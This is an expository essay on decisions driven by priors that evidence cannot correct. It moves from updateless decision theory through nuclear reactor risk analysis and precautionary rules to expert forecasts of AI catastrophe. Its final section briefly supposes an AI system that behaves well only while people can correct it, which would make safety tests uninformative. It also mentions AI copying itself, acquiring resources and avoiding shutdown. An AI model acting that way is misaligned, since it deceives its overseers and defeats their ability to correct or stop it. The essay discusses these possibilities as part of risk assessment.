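Say p is 5%, and a committed Alice sees the other driver keep going. A predictor would have swerved, so she knows that this driver is reckless, but she crashes anyway. An updating Alice would swerve and lose 9 less. But a predictor who knows that she updates will also keep going, so she loses 1 every time. The committed Alice usually loses nothing and loses 0.5 on average, so her policy is better by the prior, even though one time in twenty it makes her crash when she knows she could avoid it.

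### How old is the prior?

An updating agent's prior on a new question reflects everything it has learned so far, while a committed agent still uses the prior it had when it committed, which may have been long before. For example, the physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere had never seen such a bomb, but decades of nuclear physics had shaped their prior.

A committed agent can still use what it has learned since fixing its prior. Suppose it started with a uniform prior on the coin's chance of heads, watched a thousand tosses land tails, and then met Omega. If the next toss lands heads, Omega will pay according to what the agent would have done had it landed tails after the same thousand tosses. Both outcomes share that history, so the committed agent can use it. The chance of heads is now 1 in 1,002, agreeing to pay is worth about −$90, and the committed agent refuses,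 as an updating agent would.

A committed agent cannot use what it has learned when its payoffs interact with worlds where it would have learned something else. Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher, argued in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that with a broad enough prior this happens nearly everywhere.

He imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance each to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards admire updating, and they reward any agent whose policy is to act like an updating agent everywhere. They make an exception for the effect of their own offer, since an updating agent on Earth would ignore it. On Earth, paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin lands. If the lizards' reward is worth more than that, the committed agent will refuse to pay Omega on Earth.

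After forty years on Earth without seeing a lizard that offers rewards, an updating agent would give Lizard World practically no probability. The committed agent still gives it one half, as in its prior. Lowering that prior helps only until the reward is large enough to offset it. If the prior for Lizard World is one in a million, a reward worth about $5 billion has the same effect.

An agent needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior includes many strange worlds, some of which may reward strange behaviour on Earth. Demski first wrote that a committed agent with such a prior would probably not learn. A commenter pointed out that for every world that rewards a behaviour, another may punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the point, but doubted that all the rewards and punishments would cancel. He still expected that in many situations, possibilities the agent knows to be false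 would influence its actions more than its observations would.

### Heavens, hells and lizards

Updating agents have a similar problem. Someone who assigns a high probability to a god who never intervenes in this life but rewards people after death for not eating apples will never eat an apple. Another commenter asked how this differed from Lizard World. In both cases, the remedy seems to be a sensible prior.

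Demski replied that the committed agent is worse off because it lacks three defences that an updating agent has. First, a hypothesis about heaven or hell also predicts what the agent will observe, so evidence can raise or lower its probability. Second, a prior that favours simple hypotheses gives less weight to elaborate ones. This preference for simplicity protects less against Lizard World, because a hypothesis need not single out Earth if the lizards reward the same behaviour in many worlds. Third, designers can train an updating agent by telling it how good its options actually are, but that feedback does not change the committed agent's prior for Lizard World.

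The first defence works only when the hypotheses predict different observations. The hypothesis that a god rewards people after death predicts the same observations during life as the hypothesis that there is no god. Likewise, the hell in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior can't be observed as long as the agent keeps to its policy. Against such hypotheses, the updating agent also has only its prior, plus any feedback its designers can give. Lizard World is therefore a problem only for committed agents, since an updating agent can refute it by looking around once, but an unobservable hell is a problem for both. Irreversible disasters mostly resemble the hell, since there is little evidence of them until somebody triggers them.

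### Can a committed agent learn?

Demski extended counterfactual mugging over time to show what a failure to learn looks like. Omega comes back every week, asks for another $100, and explains that it is still using the first coin flip. If that coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week that the agent would have paid after tails. A committed agent pays forever, because each payment has the same cost and benefit under its prior. In a variant, Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin, so the agent pays for the sake of a world that is mathematically impossible.

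Demski expected readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, when they would have lost $10,000 to a coin whose result they had known all along. Several commenters did not, and one said the example was no different from a single mugging with a recurring payment. That seems right, because the agent has decisive evidence about the coin from the first week and learns nothing relevant afterwards, so repetition only raises the stakes. Demski later agreed that the example persuades only people who already share the intuition, and that Lizard World is a better example.

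He proposed two conditions that an agent capable of learning might meet. Let P₀ be the agent's prior and Pₙ what that prior would become after updating on the first n observations.

- Under *learning-UDT*, for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions are best by Pₙ.
- Under *eventual learning*, the agent at time t follows the policy that is best by an earlier set of beliefs, P_f(t), where f(t) may lag behind t but must grow without limit.

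Learning-UDT must hold for P₀ too, so the agent's decisions eventually have to be best by its original prior and by every later revision of it. That is possible only if the prior contains no interactions that last forever, which rules out Lizard World. Eventual learning instead changes how the agent decides. Suppose its beliefs lag a year behind its evidence. If Omega keeps using one coin, the agent pays $5,200 over 52 weeks and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent's beliefs never include the latest toss, so it keeps paying after tails and collecting after heads. Demski wanted something close to this combination, although he did not endorse eventual learning as a requirement of rationality.

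Both conditions have a drawback. An agent that eventually updates abandons a plan it thought best, and would have preferred to bind itself to that plan in advance. A prior that excludes lasting interactions may be wrong about the world. Demski compares such a prior to the assumption that the environment has no traps, which theorists make to study learning, not because they believe it.

Another of Demski's examples concerns an agent that does not know whether it ought to value puppies or rainbows. Each is equally likely, and the agent will find out before it acts. Rainbows are easier to make, so it can produce 100 units of value if rainbows matter and 90 if puppies do. Ordinarily, a committed agent waits and then makes the right thing, because that policy scores best. Demski then supposes that each hypothesis also gives full value to what the agent would have made in the other case, and calls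 such a hypothesis a "nosy neighbour".

| Policy | Ordinary hypotheses | Nosy hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever turns out not to matter | 0 | 95 |

With nosy hypotheses, the committed agent makes rainbows even after learning that puppies are what matters. A commenter found it hard to see how a nosy hypothesis could make sense. Demski answered that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense, and that ruling it out seems to require learning.

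### Whose prior, and from when?

Cole Wyeth objects to commitment on more general grounds in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*. He accepts that priors can be badly mistaken, but is reassured that reasonable ones should come to agree in practice. He argues that a committed agent loses this reassurance. He also asks how far back its commitments should reach. If they predate the agent's existence, it has to choose its policy while knowing nothing about the universe. If they also cover mathematics, it may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about a proof.

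Wyeth would prefer an agent that commits itself only from the present, using everything it knows at the time. He admits that this doesn't remove the problem, since such an agent could start binding itself as soon as someone switches it on.

His objection is strong where payoffs interact. Where they don't, committed agents have as much hope of agreement as updating ones, because they act the same way. In a prior-bound decision, neither has much hope of agreement on the question itself, but an updating agent can still hope to learn something useful about related questions before deciding.

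In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto describes the choice between updating and committing as a trade-off that no agent can escape. In a game of Chicken, learning about the other driver helps Alice avoid a crash, but a driver who knows she will respond to what she learns can exploit her. She may therefore want to commit before she has thought much about the other driver. If both drivers reason this way, they commit early on vague opinions and crash.

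Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that he did not recognise this as updateless decision theory. In his view, a committed agent never needs to avoid information unless someone is punishing it for having learned it. Soto agreed that a committed agent can make its acts depend on what it learns. But he argued that when it should do so depends on its prior, that no rule for this works for every set of beliefs, and that agents with different priors may commit to conflicting policies.

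The two seem to agree about how a committed agent works, but they disagree about how good its prior is likely to be when it commits. If the prior covers the situations that matter, the agent loses nothing by sticking to it. Soto thinks the world, and especially the behaviour of other clever agents, is too complicated for a prior to do that.

### Revising a committed agent's prior

Macé and his colleagues proposed a remedy for priors that leave out a possibility altogether. They call a committed agent open-minded if, on becoming aware of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the outset and switches to the policy that would have been best under that prior. The agent replaces its prior with one that covers more possibilities, but it does not update on its observations in the usual way.

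Suppose Alice has never thought of reckless drivers. She has decided never to swerve and expects every opponent to give way. When the other driver keeps going, it occurs to her that some drivers may be reckless. If she decides that she should have given this a probability of 50% from the start, above the 10% threshold for swerving, she swerves. A closed-minded Alice would ignore the new idea and crash.

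A predictor can exploit her open-mindedness. It foresees that if it keeps going, she will think of reckless drivers and swerve, so it keeps going, and she loses 1 instead of nothing. Macé and colleagues define a second kind of open-minded agent that refuses to change its policy whenever the change would let somebody exploit it in this way. That agent crashes into reckless drivers even though, by its new prior, it should have planned to swerve. Macé and colleagues show that no agent can in general both avoid this exploitation and choose the best policy by its new prior. They prefer the agent that chooses the best policy and accepts being exploited sometimes.

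They leave open how to set the new prior. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the old probabilities. An agent that gave 80% to one hypothesis and 20% to another, and now gives 10% to a third, would move the first two to 72% and 18%. Critics object that a new possibility can be a reason to change those ratios. In a preliminary note, Schipper (2025) extends the rule to an agent that has several candidate priors and some degree of confidence in each. The agent acts on the prior it trusts most, and becoming aware of a new event can make it switch to another.

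Such switches break Bayes' rule, which exposes the agent to sets of bets that guarantee it a loss. Weinstein (2012) showed in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that these losses are small if the agent replaces its model only rarely. This suggests that an agent can abandon a model that has clearly failed and still keep most of the benefits of consistency.

Demski has tried a different approach, which treats the hypotheses in the prior as parties to a bargain. In his first sketch, an agent with $500 knows that Omega will make the same offer five times, using one coin. The agent maximises the product of its wealth after heads and its wealth after tails, rather than its average wealth. Maximising this product is a standard solution to bargaining problems, due to John Nash.

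| Times the agent pays | Wealth if heads | Wealth if tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 0.25 million |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4.2 million |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6.15 million |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6.1 million |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4.05 million |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

An ordinary committed agent would pay all five times, an updating agent would never pay, and the bargaining agent pays twice. *Geometric UDT* (2025) proposes a general version of this bargaining. Each hypothesis is guaranteed at least what it would get from an updating agent, and the agent picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains above that. A hypothesis such as Lizard World can then influence the policy only if the others get something in return.

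The proposal has a serious gap. If every gain under one hypothesis is a loss under another, no policy can do better under both, so the product of gains can't rise above zero. A comment thread under *Geometric UDT* shows that one such pair leaves the agent indifferent between the fallback and policies that would do better under every other hypothesis. Demski thinks this can probably be improved.

A common argument for commitment is that an updating agent that expects to meet Omega would rewrite itself into a committed one. In 2024 Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that a committed agent would leave itself unchanged either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic versions of such results for several forms of updateless decision theory, under stated conditions.

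None of this work supplies the missing evidence. When Alice first thinks of reckless drivers, she might treat reckless and non-reckless drivers as equally likely, which gives 50%, and swerve. She might instead estimate how often people grow up to be that reckless, arrive at 5%, and crash. She has no record of how common such drivers are, so her choice depends on how she sets the new prior.

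## What can stand in for the evidence that does not arrive?

Alice has no record of reckless drivers, but she could look up how often people run red lights, or how many crashes involve a driver who never braked. Most events that people call unprecedented can be studied in a similar way. Their parts, their causes or similar events may be common, and people can collect evidence about those, as engineers have done for decades. But somebody has to connect the common things to the rare event, and there is usually much less evidence for that connection.

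### Multiplying the failure rates of parts

By 1975, standard American water-cooled power reactors had run for a combined total of about 200 years without melting a core. By the rule of three, that record could show only that the annual chance of a melt was probably below 1 in 67 per reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), often called WASH-1400, put it at about 1 in 20,000, which is about 300 times lower. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the study.

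His team calculated the lower figure from failures that do happen. They drew event trees, which start from a fault such as a broken cooling pipe and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. They also drew fault trees, which trace the failure of one system back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and operator mistakes that could cause it, and they had data on how often those occur. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that path leads to a melt once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up all the paths gives the total.

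This was an advance on polling experts, as the Atomic Energy Commission had done in 1957. Those experts put the chance of a severe accident at around one in a million per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's history *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that chance.

As with separately written versions of a program, multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, or if each probability already takes account of the failures before it. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) recounts that General Electric claimed in 1966 that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, because each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. If a flood disabled all three once in 10,000 years,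 the total would be about 1.01 in 10,000 per year, roughly a hundred times General Electric's figure. Adding a fourth such subsystem would cut the chance of them all failing independently from one in a million to one in 100 million, but leave the total almost unchanged.

The Fukushima plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, twelve would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The 2011 tsunami disabled twelve at once. A fault tree that includes the tsunami gives a sensible answer, but that answer can't be lower than the chance of a tsunami that high, which people can again estimate only from a short record and a prior.

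Rasmussen's team devoted an appendix to dependence between failures, but they did not quantify the contribution from fires, floods and earthquakes, the most likely causes of many failures at once. In the year they published, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned cables serving several safety systems, and their final report analyzed it only cursorily. They also conceded that nobody could prove they had thought of every accident sequence, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one.

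After an outside review, the Commission disavowed the report's executive summary and said it did not consider the study's estimates of overall risk reliable. Then, in 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), an article on the agency's history, that accident rescued the method. The accident began with a minor fault and got worse because of a leaking valve and operators' mistakes. Rasmussen's team had treated this kind of sequence as more important than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators. Their trees had been useful for finding weak points even if their estimate of overall risk was wrong.

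Raju counted eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years worldwide up to the end of 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. If the total of 1 in 20,000 were right, the chance of eight or more would be about 1.4 in a million. Three of the eight were at Fukushima and shared a cause, so they were not independent. Counting them as one accident leaves six, and the chance of six or more at that rate is about 1 in 7,000.

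But several of those accidents happened in reactors quite different in design from those Rasmussen studied. American reactors of his kind have had one such accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one is 17%. The American record is only 1.7 times as likely under the worldwide rate as under Rasmussen's, so several decades of operation have hardly tested his estimate for the plants it described.

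Raju also used the worldwide accident record to challenge safety claims for newer designs. Areva, the French manufacturer, claimed about seven core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. Even when Raju allowed safety to improve steadily and counted Fukushima as a single accident, he estimated a probability of only about 1 in 100 billion that the true current rate was that low. But that model capped the improvement at fiftyfold, and Areva's figure is more than 500 times below the worldwide rate, so the cap nearly ruled it out before any accidents were counted. The accident record is strong evidence that old reactors were not that safe, but much weaker evidence about a new design.

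The multiplication does work at a lower level. The NRC has compared its risk models with operating experience and found that they match fairly well on how often components fail. They also match for four of five types of safety system, with too few data to judge the fifth. The disagreement appears at a higher level, where systems fail together and the only check is the accident itself.

### Counting near misses

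The eroded seals on early Shuttle flights were near misses, and near misses are much more common than disasters. The NRC set up a programme in 1979 to make systematic use of them. Its staff read the reports that plants file when something goes wrong and estimate the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already failed. An event counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as significant if it is at least one in 1,000.

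*Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors*, an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, reports that staff evaluated 63,005 events and conditions for 1969 to 2005. Of these, 262 scored above 1 in 1 million, 26 above 1 in 1,000, and three, including the Browns Ferry fire, above 1 in 10.

Adding up the scores gives a rough estimate of how many core-damage accidents the same experience should have produced. The published bands allow a total from 0.36 to 3.6, which fits the one accident that occurred. At both ends of that range, the three worst of the 262 events supply more than four-fifths of the total, and most of the others hardly affect it. Using 262 events instead of a single accident therefore improves the estimate less than the count suggests.

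Changes in risk show up more clearly in near misses than in accidents. As of 2019, the most recent significant precursor the NRC had found was from 2002, when inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor vessel's lid. At the average rate for 1969 to 2005, about eleven would be expected between 2003 and 2018, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 70,000. Over the same years, about a hundred reactors ran without a core-damage accident, but that outcome is only twice as likely at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year as at 1 in 2,000.

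The score given to a near miss is the weak point, because it depends on a risk model. Analysts map the observed failures onto accident sequences in the model, so a near miss tells them how often the early steps of an accident happen, and fault trees supply the chance of the remaining steps (NRC, 1999). If the model lacks a sequence, an event that came close to disaster along that path can get a low score. Staff also screen out most reports before analysing them. The initial screening removed 141 of the 165 event reports for 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

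According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004), the programme also measures the risk of the whole fleet over a period, not that of any one plant.

### Choosing what to count as similar

Applying a fleet's record to one plant means treating the plant as typical of the fleet. More generally, an analyst with no record of an event can use the frequency in a reference class, a group of similar cases. But in von Mises's example, a forty-year-old man belongs to many groups, and an analyst cannot tell from the data which one to use.

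After Fukushima, several researchers estimated the frequency of core damage by dividing accidents by reactor-years. The NRC lists results from 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for American reactors at inland sites to 1 in 500 for boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima. The results differ twentyfold largely because the researchers counted different reactors and accidents. The NRC rejects all such figures as a basis for regulation because plants differ too much in design, site and operation to count as repeated trials. Its own risk models give American plants an average of about 1 in 20,000, which matches Rasmussen's figure, though the NRC calls the match largely a coincidence.

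The difficulty is greatest when the class is all of history. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill examined what he called the hinge of history hypothesis, the claim that nobody has ever lived, or ever will live, at a more influential time than ours. He wrote that some people who care about the very long-run future give this a probability of more than 10%.

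MacAskill started from a uniform prior over all the people who will ever live, or all the times at which they live. If humanity lasts a million centuries, the prior chance that any given century is the most influential is one in a million. He later used the weaker claim of being among the 100,000 or so most influential people ever, which allows for crowded centuries, but its prior is still tiny if the future is large. He thought it right to assume a large future because that is where the long-run stakes lie.

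Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a book on existential risk, objected that some decisive events can happen only once. An extinction, or the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, prevents any later one. If every century has the same unknown chance of such an event, early centuries are more likely than late ones to contain it. With a uniform prior on that chance, the probability that it comes in the next century, after n centuries without it, is

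1 / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, the same formula as the uniform-prior estimate for the Shuttle. It needs a starting date, and the table shows how much the estimate depends on it.

| Prior | Probability for this century | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over a million centuries | 1 in a million | 111,000 |
| Laplace, counting from the first *Homo sapiens* (2,000 centuries) | 1 in 2,002 | 222 |
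| Laplace, counting from the first farms (about 100 centuries) | 1 in 102 | 11 |
| Laplace, counting from now | 1 in 2 | none |

If the arguments for our special importance have a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the probability that we are that important is about a third when counting from the first humans and 1 in 1,000 with the uniform prior. Someone has also proposed counting from now, on the grounds that only future events are in question. The result also depends on the unit of time. Counting from now in years instead of centuries gives a 99% chance that the event comes within a hundred years.

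MacAskill put the probability that ours is the most influential century at between 0.1% and 1%. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six. The estimates concern different questions, but much of the gap between them comes from the choice of prior. Ord seems right that a one-time event should not have a uniform prior over all of time. But his replacement prior assumes a constant chance per century, and people who think this century is special mostly think so because they believe the chance has changed.

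### Waiting, and trying a little first

Fleet records, near misses and reference classes are all sources of existing evidence. People can sometimes also gather more before they commit.

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knew what it would be worth if left alone. Suppose that developing a valley brings a gain of 1 in the first decade. After that it brings 10 more if the valley was nothing special, and a loss of 12 if it held something precious. Let p be the probability that it was nothing special. Developing now is worth

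1 + 10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 11

which is positive when p is above 50%. A planner who ignores the possibility of learning more would develop at that point.

If surveys will settle the question within ten years, though, the planner can wait and develop only if the valley is nothing special. Waiting is worth 10p, so developing now is better only if p is above 92%. Economists call the extra value of keeping the land intact to use later information its quasi-option value. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

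Waiting also reduces the influence of the prior. Two planners who put p at 20% and 80% would make opposite choices if they had to decide once and for all, but if they can learn, both wait and then both do whatever the surveys recommend. The choice is still prior-bound for planners who put p above 92%, since they never order the surveys. (Asking a mentor does something similar for a learning agent.)

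The argument for delay assumes that we can learn about the land without developing it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". If only development reveals what the land holds, we learn nothing by waiting, and the argument fails.

A small trial may then help. Suppose the planner develops a tenth of the valley and learns from it in ten years what the whole is worth. If the result is good, the planner develops the rest. If it is bad, the loss is a tenth as large. The trial is worth 11.2p − 1.1, so it beats doing nothing when p is above about 10% and beats developing everything when p is below 92%. Planners with priors anywhere between those values would therefore agree to it.

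The trial works only if a tenth of the valley shows what would happen in the whole valley and any bad outcome stays within that tenth. Some harms appear only at full scale, and for these a good trial result has a likelihood ratio near 1. Other harms can't be tested at a small scale. Releasing a few self-spreading organisms carries most of the risk of releasing many, and the agent in Heaven or Hell can't press a button partway.

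Delay can also do harm that is sometimes irreversible. The OECD notes that spending on a policy may be as impossible to recover as a lost benefit, as with a fishing fleet that has no other use. Waiting to learn more about the climate avoids spending that could not be recovered, but it adds carbon dioxide that is hard to remove. The original question therefore includes which irreversible mistake would be worse, and people with different priors disagree about that.

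### Deciding with several priors

Suppose reasonable people still disagree after using the available substitutes for evidence. A town can build a dam with an untested design, which is worth 10 if it holds and −990 if it fails, while not building is worth 0. If the probability of failure is p, the expected value of building is 10 − 1,000p. Some engineers put p at 0.1%, and others, who expect shared causes of failure missing from the fault tree, put it at 1.8%.

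| Option | Value if p = 0.1% | Value if p = 1.8% | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Under expected utility, the confident engineers should build and the worried ones should not. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gives axioms for a rule that uses the whole set of priors. The rule picks the option whose lowest expected utility across the set is highest. Under this rule, the town does not build, because its lowest expected utility is −8 if it builds and 0 if it does not.

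*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best one available under the same prior, then picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. Not building has a regret of 8 when p is 1.8%, and building has a regret of 9 when p is 0.1%, so the rule favours not building. With two options like these, it gives the same answer as averaging the two extreme priors. The average here is 0.95%, just under the 1% at which building breaks even.

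For people who would prefer not to choose between such rules, *Objective and Subjective Rationality* describes a stricter standard: one option is better than another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. That standard does not settle what to do about the dam, and the town still has to act. The paper treats maxmin as a way to complete the ranking from the same set of priors.

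Precautionary rules come in many versions, most of which shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to take the risk. A strict version applies maxmin over every probability from 0 to 1, which gives building a worst value of −990 however good the engineering. But if doing nothing could leave the town without water in a drought, also at a loss of 990, the strict rule rates both options equally bad. Milder versions ignore implausible dangers, so they too need somebody to decide how improbable a danger must be before it can be ignored.

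### Is caution just a pessimistic prior?

Critics say that maxmin relies on a hidden pessimistic prior. They are right about a single choice like the dam, where the town acts exactly as if it believed p was 1.8%.

Defenders can reply that no single prior explains all of the rule's choices, because the worst prior depends on the option. Take a ticket that pays $1 if the dam fails and another that pays $1 if it holds. Under maxmin they are worth 0.1 cents and 98.2 cents, a total of 98.3 cents, whereas any single probability would give a total of one dollar. So maxmin reflects a distinct attitude, an unwillingness to rely on either engineer's number. But most people who decide about an unprecedented risk face one choice between acting and not acting, and a single prior could explain that choice equally well.

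In *The ambiguity aversion literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that treating such caution as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, including sensitivity to sunk costs and aversion to information. The doctor who diagnosed patients better before learning their address shows how aversion to information arises. A doctor who judges by the worst case, and knows that the address will replace a sound plan with a coin toss, would pay not to learn it.

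Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that these implications result from basic trade-offs that arise naturally when probabilities are unclear. The doctor's case partly supports him. A doctor who could commit to diagnosing flu every time would have no reason to avoid the address. The problem comes from combining three things, which are holding several priors, updating each of them, and making a new choice afterwards, and giving up any one of them removes it.

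This inconsistency has no effect on a decision about which no news is coming. It matters much more to the planner in the valley, whose only reason to wait is the surveys. If they used maxmin and expected to change their mind for the worse, they might refuse the surveys.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accepted in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them. The town has the same problem if it uses a set of priors. If the worried engineers revise their estimate from 1.8% to 0.9%, building is worth at least 1 under every prior in the set, and the town builds the dam under maxmin.

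## How far do these limits apply to judgements of AI catastrophe?

The two groups of engineers in the dam example differed by a factor of 18. People who have studied advanced AI for years differ by a factor of more than 100 in how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe from which humanity cannot recover. The worry is that AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control, or could give a small group the means to kill enormous numbers of people. Only some of the mechanisms described so far apply to these judgements, although the absence of any such catastrophe makes them look like a clear case of a prior that evidence cannot correct.

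### Which limits apply?

A clean record is weak evidence of safety here, as it was for the Space Shuttle. A 20% chance of an AI catastrophe between 2023 and 2100, spread evenly, would be about 0.29% a year. Three years without a catastrophe are only 1.009 times as likely if there is no danger as they are under that estimate. Most people who worry about an AI catastrophe expect the danger to come from systems more capable than today's, and on that view those three years are hardly evidence of safety.

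Developers also replace their models quickly, and what testers learned about one model may not hold for the next. Some steps are irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that define it), because the developer cannot get the copies back.

Tests of AI systems have a weakness that resembles the hell in Leike and Hutter's proof. A system that behaves well only while people can correct it would pass the same tests as a system that is always safe. If it hid the difference perfectly, each passed test would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so passing more tests would add no evidence of safety. The anthropic shadow hardly matters here, because no earlier AI disaster could have prevented observers from existing.

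"One-shot" fits AI catastrophe less well than "rare" or "irreversible" does. The final catastrophe could happen only once, but AI systems would first have to acquire certain abilities, use them against people's wishes and defeat attempts to stop them. People can watch repeatedly for weaker versions of each of these.

### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. They were specialists in the various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and about 2%. The participants had four months of discussion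 and incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much.

One possible explanation was that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly. The institute tested this with a smaller group in April and May 2023, and published the study in 2024. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were specialists recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million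 years. The table draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* and the full report behind it.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
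| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The organisers picked people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common each view is. Its persistence is more informative. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to anything they heard in the study. In follow-up surveys, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

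The sceptical and concerned groups mostly agreed that very capable AI is coming. They disagreed about how soon it would far surpass people in everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned began with the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Each starting point is a choice of reference class, and observing AI does not show which class it belongs to.

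The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, sorts the premises in such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Observation bears most directly on the factual premises.

### What would close the gap?

The best question the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities would narrow it even less.

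One of the study's notes describes a hypothetical question about as informative as the good ones that at least half the participants in each group found. A sceptic who starts at 1% would move to 3.37% if the answer were yes and to 0.41% if it were no, so for the sceptic a "yes" has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 in favour of catastrophe. At the end of the study, the two groups' medians were 0.12% and 20%, a factor of about 208 apart in odds. Moving a sceptic from the lower median to the higher would take more than four independent "yes" answers to questions like this. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues drew up 75 further candidate questions from interviews with 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters.

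A good question does not necessarily bring people closer to agreement. The same note describes a concerned participant who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and would lower it to 6.2% if the answer were "yes", a likelihood ratio of about 5 against catastrophe. The concerned group cared most about questions on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Evidence that would change one group's forecasts might therefore not change the other's.

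### Did the short-run forecasts identify the better judges?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
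| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists' forecasts by a factor of about 65. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to the factor for a single outcome. Both groups underestimated the improvement.

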